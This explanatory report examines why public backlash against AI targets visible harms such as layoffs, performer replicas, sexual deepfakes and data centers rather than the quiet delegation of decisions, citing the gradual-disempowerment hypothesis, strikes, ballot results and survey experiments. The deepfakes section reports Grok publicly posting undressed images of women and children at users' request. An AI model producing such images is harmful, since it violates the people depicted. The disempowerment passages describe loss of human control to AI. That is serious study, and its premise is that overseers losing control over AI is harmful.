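# Why backlash against AI targets visible job loss and not the delegation of decisions

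## What does the claim say?

Backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is collective action to stop, reverse or restrict some use of the technology. It can include strikes, lawsuits, petitions and votes. One claim is that this backlash responds to harms people can see. People organise when someone loses a job to AI, or when somebody uses it to copy an actor's voice or make a sexual image of a person without that person's consent. They seldom organise when a bank, an employer or a public agency lets software take over its decisions, although that change may do more to weaken human control over society.

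A visible harm here is a loss that falls on identifiable people at a known time and seems to have a clear cause. Jedlička (2026) remarks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that whether AI really led to a layoff matters less than whom the public holds responsible. Delegation of decisions means passing the power to make decisions, such as whom to hire, lend to, pay or investigate, from people to software, which can happen without anyone losing a job.

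### Gradual disempowerment

The worry about delegation draws heavily on the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden AI takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in *Position*. A first version of the paper came out in January and a conference version in July.

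The argument depends on why economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do. They do so partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without anyone exercising control, because governments and firms have always needed human labour and thought to function, and that need gives them a reason to look after the people who supply it.

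AI could remove the need for human involvement. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Voting and buying could also lose influence, since companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement eventually lose their place to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of human influence could be permanent and, in the worst case, end in human extinction.

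Nobody has to intend this. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how it might happen. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system and outcompetes firms that rely on human traders, so its rivals adopt AI too. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. The first adopters never feel disempowered, because the technology is a success for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes firms replacing human managers with AI through a series of small decisions, each of which makes sense because it saves time or money.

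In the plain-language summary of *Position*, Kulveit and his co-authors ask, "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" They answer, "Not necessarily," because pressures in one part of society spread to the others. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that profit from automation would lobby the same state. AI could also give governments new influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to coordinate.

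That reason mostly concerns whether resistance would work. The claim about backlash adds an earlier obstacle, which is that people may not try. (Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, makes a related argument about institutions, which he thinks favour visible crises over invisible structural risks.)

Jedlička doubts that the public would be as passive as the gradual scenarios assume. He also objects that these scenarios include only the feedback loops that make matters worse and omit those that would slow the process. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Swing Riots against threshing machines two decades later, and to the Writers Guild of America, which struck and bargained for rules on AI. These cases are good grounds for expecting a fight over AI, but all of them were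 fights over livelihoods. He also lists hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI systems by poisoning their training data, and he expects a loss of autonomy to provoke people too. But his argument rests mostly on the historical cases, which hardly test that expectation.

### Two lenders

Job loss and delegation are easy to confuse because they often happen together. Imagining two lenders helps to distinguish them.

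One lender buys software that collects and checks applicants' paperwork, then dismisses its loan officers. A handful of senior managers read the files and decide who gets a loan. The lender has cut jobs without delegating any lending decisions to software.

The other lender keeps all its loan officers and gives them a model that reads each application and recommends a decision for them to sign. In the early months, the officers check the files themselves and sometimes disagree with the model. But its recommendations usually look reasonable and the queue is long, so after a while they sign without reading the files. Everyone still has a job and a person still signs each letter, but the model determines the outcome of every application. This is nominal human review, in which a person formally approves a decision that software has in practice made.

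People who design these systems often worry that reviewers will drift into signing without reading. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who are asked for approval too often may start to approve by rule of thumb, without really checking. It also uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a human expert has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there to absorb the liability. A loan officer who has to answer for the model's bad loans would be in roughly that position.

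The lender that dismissed its loan officers will probably be the one with pickets outside. Those officers know when they were dismissed and who signed the letter, and they know one another. At the lender that kept its staff, the officers have little to complain about, and an applicant who is refused gets the same sort of letter she would have received the year before. She might object strongly if she knew the lender had delegated the decision to AI. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* reports this discomfort and adds that consumers rarely deal with such tools directly and often do not know that a business is using them.

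The model in this example may or may not lend well, and it may be fairer than the officers were. Delegation changes who decides, and it can make decisions better or worse.

### Four statements in one

The claim combines four statements:

1. Visible harms from AI mobilize people.
2. The delegation of decisions to AI does not.
3. The difference comes from how visible the two are, and not from how much people care about them.
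4. Delegation matters more than job loss for human control over society.

The statement about visibility makes sense only if there is a difference in backlash to explain. Apart from that, the four statements are fairly independent. For example, someone could accept that people ignore delegation but think they are right to ignore it.

### Opinion, salience and mobilization

Much of the evidence on these statements comes from polls, which are easy to misread because findings about opinion, salience and mobilization are often mistaken for one another. Opinion is what people answer when a pollster asks them about an issue. Salience is how much the issue is on their minds when they vote, campaign or govern. Mobilization is collective action that takes effort or carries risk, such as striking, protesting, petitioning, suing or voting on the issue.

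Salience is the hardest of them to measure. Pollsters usually ask an open question about the most important problem facing the country, as the political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison explain in Good Authority (2024). Critics object that this question mixes up how important an issue is with how badly things are going, and that some respondents report what they think other people worry about. Pollsters can instead ask how much an issue matters to the respondent personally, but respondents can then call every issue very important, even though attention is limited and more of it for one issue leaves less for others.

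Salience can also change very fast. Dennison and Kriesi (2023), in *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape*, cite a European survey in which people name the two most important issues facing their country. Fewer than 10% of Germans named immigration in 2014, and over 80% did in 2016. Across 28 countries, Dennison and Kriesi found that radical right parties did better after the salience of immigration rose, and social democrats and the radical left did better after the salience of unemployment rose. Salience tended to follow events, such as changes in the unemployment rate. Opinion can stay almost the same while salience changes. A study of attitudes to immigration after COVID-19 by Dennison, Kustov and Andrew Geddes, listed in the Good Authority article, found little change in policy preferences and big drops in salience.

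A poll can show that a large majority wants humans to make lending decisions without showing whether the issue would change anyone's vote. Kustov and Dennison give the example of gun control in the United States, which has majority support but keeps failing because a small group of opponents cares about it much more than the majority does.

Mobilization is rarer still. According to Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, even mass mobilization seldom involves more than a few percent of a population. Between 2002 and 2010, surveys in 16 European countries found that 6–7% of people had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year, and about a quarter had signed a petition. One explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson, is that self-interested people let others do the work when everyone will share the benefit, as with a law against pollution. Klandermans thinks this explains why people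 stay home much better than why anyone takes part. To explain participation, he adds identification with a group, the wish to express a conviction, and anger.

People also stay away from protests for reasons unrelated to their views. Klandermans and Oegema, who studied the Dutch peace movement in the 1980s, list four reasons people miss a mass demonstration: they do not sympathise with the movement, no organiser reached them, they sympathise but are not motivated enough to go, or something prevents them from going on the day. Only the first is a matter of opinion. The absence of marches against automated lending is therefore weak evidence that people approve of it, or even that they do not mind it.

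### What would count against each statement

If several large employers cut jobs and publicly blamed AI, but nobody struck, sued or changed their vote, that would count against the claim that visible harms mobilize people. Polls showing widespread fear of job loss would not offset this evidence, because such fear is an opinion until somebody acts on it. A small turnout would prove little either way, because turnout is nearly always small. A better test would compare layoffs that employers blame on AI with similarly sized layoffs that have another cause.

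Repeated revolts against automated decisions would count against the claim that delegation does not mobilize people. A single revolt would not be enough, because the claim is only that such revolts are rare. It can also be hard to tell what a revolt is about. If a government's software wrongly stops people's benefits and they protest in the streets, they may be objecting to the lost money, which is a visible harm, or to the delegation. Their demands can help show which. People who want the error corrected and their payments restored may be content for software to keep deciding, whereas people who want officials to make the decisions again oppose delegation itself. A list of famous revolts cannot show how often delegation meets resistance, because revolts get into the news and transfers of authority that nobody notices do not.

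Testing whether visibility makes the difference would require making delegation visible and changing nothing else. A study could tell some rejected loan applicants that a model refused them, and see whether they complain, sue or organise more than applicants who think a loan officer did. If they don't, visibility was not the obstacle. They may care less about who decides than about the decision itself, or they may find it harder to be angry with a machine. The discomfort that Consumer Reports found is some evidence against indifference, though it is again only evidence about opinion.

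The statement that delegation matters more is the hardest to test, because it is partly a forecast. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the forecast into four steps: authority passes to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not establish permanent loss, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On this view, the lender that kept its loan officers has lost very little so long as it could hand decisions back to them and they still knew how to judge an application. Cases of organisations taking decisions back from software without much difficulty would therefore weaken the statement.

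Expert opinion gives the claim limited support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists the loss of human agency and autonomy as a separate risk and defines it partly by the delegation of key decisions. One anonymous participant put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from this risk at 10% if things go on as they are, and at 5% with pragmatic countermeasures. These are one person's guesses, and listing a risk separately does not show that it is larger than the others.

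The statement could also be wrong if delegation turns out to be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably served human interests could be a grave mistake. Its author also finds it more plausible that a few owners and officials would gain power than that everyone would lose it. On that view, the main concern at a lender would be who controls the model.

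The claim may understate how much job loss matters. If people have much of their political influence because others need their labour, then those who lose their jobs lose some control as well as their wages, and those who organise against layoffs are defending both.

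## Which uses of AI have drawn organised opposition?

Most organised opposition to AI has targeted one of four things: the replacement of performers, sexual deepfakes (realistic sexual images of real people, made without their consent), layoffs that employers attribute to AI, and data centers (the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models). Data centers provoked the widest opposition of the four in 2026. They are a useful test of the claim because building one neither puts local people out of work nor hands any decision to software.

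Dislike of AI extends well beyond the targets of organised opposition. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of random samples of Americans, and all five found more people negative about AI than positive. In Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it. The worry about decisions is nearly as common as the worry about jobs, but it concerns personal dependence on AI rather than a bank or an agency delegating its decisions.

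### Performers

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 were the first large labour disputes over generative AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days. The contract that ended its strike regulated the use of AI, but it also set minimum staffing for writers' rooms and pay for streaming shows, as the Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations noted. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that summer and autumn. It was worried about digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Its negotiators accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for one day and reuse the scans forever. The studios denied this.

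Both unions made their demands of the studios, not the companies that build AI. AI was one of several grievances for both, so the length of their strikes is a poor measure of anger about AI. The length of the video game performers' strike, from July 2024 to June 2025, is a better measure because the two sides had already settled most other issues. One remaining dispute was whether the AI rules would protect performers who supply only a character's movements. The strike ended with rules on consent and disclosure, and performers gained the right to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

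Film and television actors won similar rules on consent in their 2023 contract. An employer owns the replica it makes of an actor, but it needs the actor's consent to use it and, in most cases, must make a further payment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024).

The union used the next round of bargaining to close gaps. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new terms, which run from July 2026 to June 2030. A studio that builds a replica from ordinary footage now has to follow the same rules as one that uses a scanner. Studios may digitally alter a performance without asking again if they keep to what was "scripted", which now covers only a script that the actor had received by the time she performed the scene. From July 2027, new productions will need consent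 to dub an actor into another language with a replica. During a strike, a studio may not use a replica if it would need the actor's consent and the actor could have refused the work.

The contract also covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look human but are not recognisable copies of any real person. A well-known example is the AI actress Tilly Norwood, discussed in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" beyond what a replica of a real actor could bring. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than what the studio would have paid a human actor for the role. However, a statement of intent is weaker than a ban, and the studio is the first to judge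 whether a synthetic adds enough value.

The writers won something closer to a rule of human authorship. Their 2023 contract does not treat AI output as literary material, so a studio cannot hand a writer an AI-generated draft and pay only the lower rate for a rewrite. A writer may use AI with the company's consent, but the company cannot require it and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the 2026 deal as fairly light on AI. The WGA's own summary lists one addition to the 2023 protections, on licensing scripts to train AI.

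All these clauses address who decides, but only in a limited way. An actor can veto some uses of her own face. A writer can refuse to use software for writing, which partly involves deciding on plot and character. But a casting director could follow an AI model's ranking of every audition tape without breaching any of the AI clauses. The casting terms in the agents' summary cover matters such as the privacy of audition recordings and an actor's chance to ask for a live video audition, but they do not restrict software that screens applicants.

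The contracts are also strictest where an audience would recognise the person. A studio generally needs consent to use a replica of an actor. If it licenses films or scripts to an outside company to train a commercial AI system, it only has to notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence and any payment. An actor can point to a replica of herself, but nobody can pick out her contribution to a trained model. This difference fits the idea that people fight over what they can see. It may also exist because studios usually own the films and scripts, which strengthens their position when they license them.

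Neither union went on strike in 2026. Writers ratified their contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). Over 90% of the actors who voted approved theirs, though only about 19% of those eligible voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

### Sexual deepfakes

The outcry of early 2026 began with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok publicly posted the resulting images, some of which showed children.

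Governments and campaigners reacted within weeks. Between 10 and 12 January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Advocacy groups urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over images of her. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, but critics thought this made matters worse. It then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

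The victims had lost control of their own image, and most had no job at stake. Critics blamed the users who typed the requests but directed their demands mainly at X and xAI. They wanted the companies to block such requests and remove the pictures, and several governments promised new laws. The campaigners' concern was that the images should not exist. They were not objecting to delegation, since software can block a request as well as a person can.

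The episode offers some evidence that visibility matters. "Nudify" apps had produced similar images for years, but users usually made them in private. Grok posted them under the victim's own photograph, where she, her friends and any journalist could see the picture, the request and the account that had produced it. The same kind of harm became far easier to see and to trace to a company. The comparison is imperfect, because Grok also made it easy for very many people to create such images, and anything Musk does attracts attention.

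### Layoffs

If job loss mobilizes people, layoffs that employers attribute to AI should provoke a strong reaction. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. Employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts in the first ten months of 2026, around 20% of the total. Only economic conditions ranked higher, at 130,531.

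The known protests have been small by comparison. In May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, as it reorganised around AI. In one response, the board of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, issued a statement calling on tech workers to organise. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026) publicised the statement.

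In response to layoffs across the tech industry, more than 100 Google employees rallied outside the company's headquarters in July, and union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to its chief executive. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) lists their demands as guaranteed severance, the option of taking it as extended paid leave, and an end to performance quotas. None of these demands concerns AI. Ending the quotas would change how managers judge their staff, but not whether managers or software judge them.

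Other unions have named AI directly. A photograph in Smith (2026), *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, shows the New York Times union rallying on 20 May for stronger AI protections, along with affordable health care, hybrid work and higher wages. At Yale University, a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers published a report on what it calls "passive automation". According to Deminne (2026), *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*, the union says that AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs. No single employee would easily notice such a loss, but a union can make it visible by comparing reports from members across the university.

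These rallies, petitions and reports are mobilization, but they are small relative to 121,401 job cuts, and none of them is a strike. This counts against the claim that visible job loss provokes backlash. One explanation is that it is often unclear whether AI caused the cuts. Kate Fortmueller, who researches labour in film and television at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that chief executives want to make anyway. Economists at Goldman Sachs think a wave of AI layoffs has yet to arrive, and employers cited AI for only 1,265 cuts in October. An employee who loses her job under those conditions may well blame the chief executive rather than the software.

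Another explanation is that many of the people affected had no union to call a strike, though that may be changing. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes tech workers forming and joining unions as the latest stage of a backlash that began with data centers.

### Data centers

In Hilliard, Ohio, Amazon Web Services began building a data center beside a playground and near an elementary school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed two local mothers. Annette Singh can no longer see deer among the trees and farmland that used to border the park, and her friend Annie Cannelongo can now hear the highway from her house. Singh collected signatures at her book club for a statewide ban, which had little chance of reaching the ballot.

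By then, similar disputes were under way across the country. In July, the month of a demonstration in Frederick, Maryland, *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) covered the spread of local resistance. In August, *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (Axios, 2026) described scattered local objections growing into a national movement, with candidates in both parties distancing themselves from projects their own leaders had sought.

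On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 40 of the 41 as going against development, and so did Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, who sorted them by type:

| Measure | Result | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Approved | 5 |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites only | Approved | 12 |
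| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | Approved | 2 |
| Requirement for voters to approve certain projects | Approved | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | Approved | 1 |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | Approved | 2 |
| Measure favouring data centers | Defeated | 13 |
| Extra review of certain developments | Defeated | 1 |

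The vote on extra review in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only result that favored the industry. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, including seven of the defeated ones that expressed support for data centers. The places that voted were also not a random sample. More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), so many of these towns already had people willing to collect signatures. Even so, opponents of data centers won almost everywhere, which agrees with the October ABC News poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers.

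Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the recall and an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a data center in their community and 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second figure is evidence that the issue mattered to people when they voted, but it probably overstates how much, because the pollsters named the issue instead of asking voters to name one, and they combined AI with data centers.

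In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on data centers and unseated the governor, Greg Abbott. The argument there was partly about money. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the state's tax exemption for data centers will cost close to $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told her that residents of rural counties had noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centers.

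### What data center opponents object to

Opponents of data centers mostly talk about local effects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land, strain on the local grid, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door. Mahoney also traces the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups fought pollution from an xAI facility, and connects it to a long history of placing polluting industry in communities of color.

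The startup Prophecy Gov collected 10,202 public comments on data centers from 417 local government meetings held in 2026. More than 90% were negative, and water was the leading concern, but only 21% mentioned AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals*. Based on polling, the researcher Andy Masley thinks that bills and noise drive the opposition more than scepticism about AI or distrust of big technology companies, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026).

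The comments may understate how much people mind AI. A zoning board can do little about the future of work, so a sensible speaker will talk about water use and noise, which it can act on. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, doubts that the opposition is purely local, because roughly 70% of people in both parties oppose data centers whether or not they live near one. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future. The local and broader explanations could both be right about different people, since someone in Hilliard can object to the noise while someone 200 miles away objects to what the industry is building.

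Some of the losses may not be real. Mahoney writes that the growth of data centers has contributed to soaring utility prices nationwide. Garimella, who has studied data centers for almost a year, says that through 2024 they did not raise electricity bills and in some places lowered them. If he is right, many people voted against a harm that had not yet happened. Many of the measures also concerned sites where nobody had built anything. People evidently can organise before they have suffered a loss. It may be enough that they expect one and have something obvious to blame for it, such as a data center.

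Of the four targets, data centers therefore give the clearest support to the idea that visibility matters, and the clearest reason to doubt that jobs matter most. Developers even offer jobs as a benefit of data centers, though Garimella thinks few people defend the centers partly because they provide so few jobs.

Some opponents did make demands about who decides. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves the final say over any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, did the same for a proposed site if the project costs more than $450 million. Mahoney describes a wider demand for a meaningful say in whether data centers get built. People will evidently organise over authority as well as water, but these voters were taking authority back from councils and developers.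 No software system had the power to approve a data center, so the votes do not show how people would respond if one did.

Garimella suggests that this fight also grew so large because, for the first time in twenty years, ordinary people control something the big technology companies need, namely land, zoning and permits. Performers had similar leverage, because the studios needed them to sign a new contract. Most dismissed office workers had nothing comparable to withhold, which may be why so many job cuts led to so few protests. If leverage matters that much, the lack of protest over delegated decisions may have less to do with visibility than the claim assumes, since a loan applicant, for example, has no such leverage over a bank.

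That explanation works less well for public agencies, since voters choose the officials who run them. Bonatesta notes that on the same day as the data center votes, some Americans also voted on local measures about surveillance cameras. Voters can therefore use the ballot against technology their own government operates, as well as against buildings a company wants to put up.

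## Does fear of job loss turn into political action?

Surveys and experiments mostly suggest that people who fear losing their jobs to AI rarely act on that fear politically. Many people expect AI to destroy jobs and want politicians to respond, but few take even an easy step to bring that about. It is therefore not surprising that protests against AI layoffs have been small.

### From wanting action to taking it

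In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and measured both what people wanted and what they did. Most respondents read one of three versions of a statement by a fictitious politician. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. A control group of 3,304 people read no statement.

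Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the three statements.

In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. Not everyone willing to sign opposed AI. Of the whole group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one, which supports the technology.

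The statements changed these answers by the following amounts, in percentage points relative to the control group:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not of the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaigner against AI layoffs would say. People who read the pessimistic statement were more likely to want intervention and 12 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their view, but they were about as willing to sign a petition as people who had read nothing. The experiment was large enough to detect changes of about three points, so the warning probably had no big effect on willingness to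 sign in either direction. Most people may already have believed most of the warning, since it raised concern about job losses mainly among those who had started out optimistic.

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The polling company did not allow a link to the petition next to the question about signing, so respondents reached it only on the last screen, which explains some of the drop. Even so, signing an online petition takes about as little effort as any political action. Among those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one, so only about 1% of the sample signed a petition devoted to protecting workers. Battiston and colleagues could not tell which statement each signer had read, so the table shows effects on intentions rather than on signing.

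The researchers calculate that 3% of the population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. This assumes that every American would see the petition and receive a link, as the survey respondents did. Most people never hear of a given petition. Similarly, some sympathisers of the Dutch peace movement stayed at home because no organiser had reached them.

When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the differences in policy views produced by the statements had disappeared. Half of these people said they had become or would become politically active on the topic, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues.

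### General warnings and personal ones

Experiments from before ChatGPT had already found weak reactions to warnings about automation. In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang reported on three studies in which she told people how automation threatened jobs. Their opposition to immigration and trade did not change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang explained in a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that they also did not become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, point out that the information changed what Zhang's respondents believed about the risks, but not which policies they wanted.

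Comparing layoffs that have different causes can show whether people react to AI or just to unemployment. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 Americans read a news story about a food manufacturer dismissing 20% of its workforce. One version gave no reason for the layoffs, and another explained that machines would replace the workers. On average, the two groups did not differ in their support for retraining, financial help for the unemployed, taxes and regulation for firms, tariffs, or limits on immigration.

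Close to 75% of readers supported retraining and financial help for the dismissed workers when the story gave no cause for the dismissals, and blaming machines did not raise that support. Ladreit found two likely reasons. Readers were more inclined to think the firm was justified if it was automating, and after reading about the machines they worried more about American jobs in general but not about their own occupation.

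Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found a stronger reaction to a more personal threat. They asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. They then told some of the workers the average estimate from an earlier survey of people in the same occupation, which was good news for some and bad news for others.

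Workers who received bad news wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income. When the figure they were given was 50 to 100 percentage points above their own estimate, their preferred tax rate rose by 4 points and the basic income they wanted more than doubled. Workers who received bad news also said they were more likely to join a union to protect their jobs, but not more likely to retrain or change occupation. However, they were less inclined to vote in the next presidential election as a result of the news.

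Zhang also gave some respondents information about their own jobs, and it did not change their policy views, so we can't simply conclude that people ignore threats to others and act on threats to themselves. One possible reason for the different results is that Golin and Rauh separated workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought from those who learned it was lower. If good and bad news push people in opposite directions, an average across everyone will hide much of the effect.

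Some recent evidence suggests that a personal threat matters. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. Kuo and co-authors (2021) found that workers worried about losing their jobs to technology wanted to slow it down. Demanding restrictions on AI is much closer to backlash than demanding higher unemployment benefits, because people who demand benefits accept that the jobs will go.

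Concern for other people's jobs seems instead to move people left on social policy. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues had 1,041 British adults do realistic work tasks, about half of them with ChatGPT. Those who used it were no more afraid for their own jobs than the rest and were less likely to want limits on AI, but they moved left on social policy. Haslberger and colleagues attribute this shift to concern for workers who might lose out. If that explanation is right, people can worry about AI unemployment and vote for a larger welfare state without opposing the technology.

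### Why offshoring makes people angrier

Trade and immigration have drawn more political anger than automation, even though technology has probably eliminated more jobs. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) asked 3,500 Americans to imagine a local company laying off 1,000 employees. Some read that the company was moving production abroad, some that new technology was replacing the workers, and some that the company was going bankrupt.

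Agreement that political leaders should prevent layoffs was 14 percentage points higher when the layoffs were caused by offshoring rather than bankruptcy, and 9 points higher when they were caused by automation rather than bankruptcy. Offshoring also made people about 5% more favourable to leaders with authoritarian traits, such as a willingness to use force or ignore rules, but automation did not. The article came out in 2025, but the survey dates from the winter of 2021–22, so respondents were probably thinking more of robots than of chatbots.

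The increase of 9 points seems to conflict with Ladreit's finding that blaming machines made no difference, but the different comparison groups may explain this. A bankrupt company has little choice about dismissing its staff, whereas Ladreit's manufacturer was restructuring and had evidently chosen to dismiss them. Both results would make sense if people object to layoffs that a company could have avoided, and object no more strongly when a machine takes the job.

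Baccini and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to layoffs caused by offshoring than to layoffs caused by robots, even when both were equally visible. Their experiment described the same number of jobs lost in the same place, with a clearly stated cause. Visibility alone, a popular explanation for the greater anger at offshoring, therefore cannot account for the difference. It probably still matters in real life, where a whole factory closes and moves abroad, while robots may take over one task at a time without attracting attention.

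Baccini and colleagues suggest that voters' reactions depend partly on who gains. Offshoring benefits foreign workers, an identifiable group whom voters can resent and politicians can attack, but automation has no obvious equivalent. New technology also benefits many voters and reminds people of progress. Respondents in the experiment wanted leaders to prevent layoffs caused by technology, which counts against another theory, that people see technological change as unstoppable and therefore not a matter for politicians.

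*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Respondents thought a firm's decision to automate was fairer when they read about possible benefits as well as lost jobs and wages. Price changes influenced their judgement most, and cuts of 20–50% made automation seem much fairer. None of this changed which policies people wanted, and retraining remained their favourite whatever they had read.

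Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI with offshoring in a study of 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, especially if they were Democrats. They also cared about prices at least as much as jobs. This could make it harder for a union to win public sympathy, because the customers it appeals to may welcome the savings.

Politicians also seem to gain less from the issue. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) studied whether candidates could win support by promising to protect workers from technological change. According to Battiston and colleagues, such promises are less effective than similar promises about offshoring or immigration.

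Some people who lose work to machines may blame foreigners instead. Baccini and colleagues cite research linking automation to support for the radical right in Europe and to Donald Trump's victory in 2016, but warn that the effects of automation are hard to separate from those of globalization. Ladreit found a hint of misplaced blame among people who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition. When the news story gave no reason for the layoffs, they supported tariffs and limits on immigration more than others did. The difference disappeared when the story gave machines as the cause.

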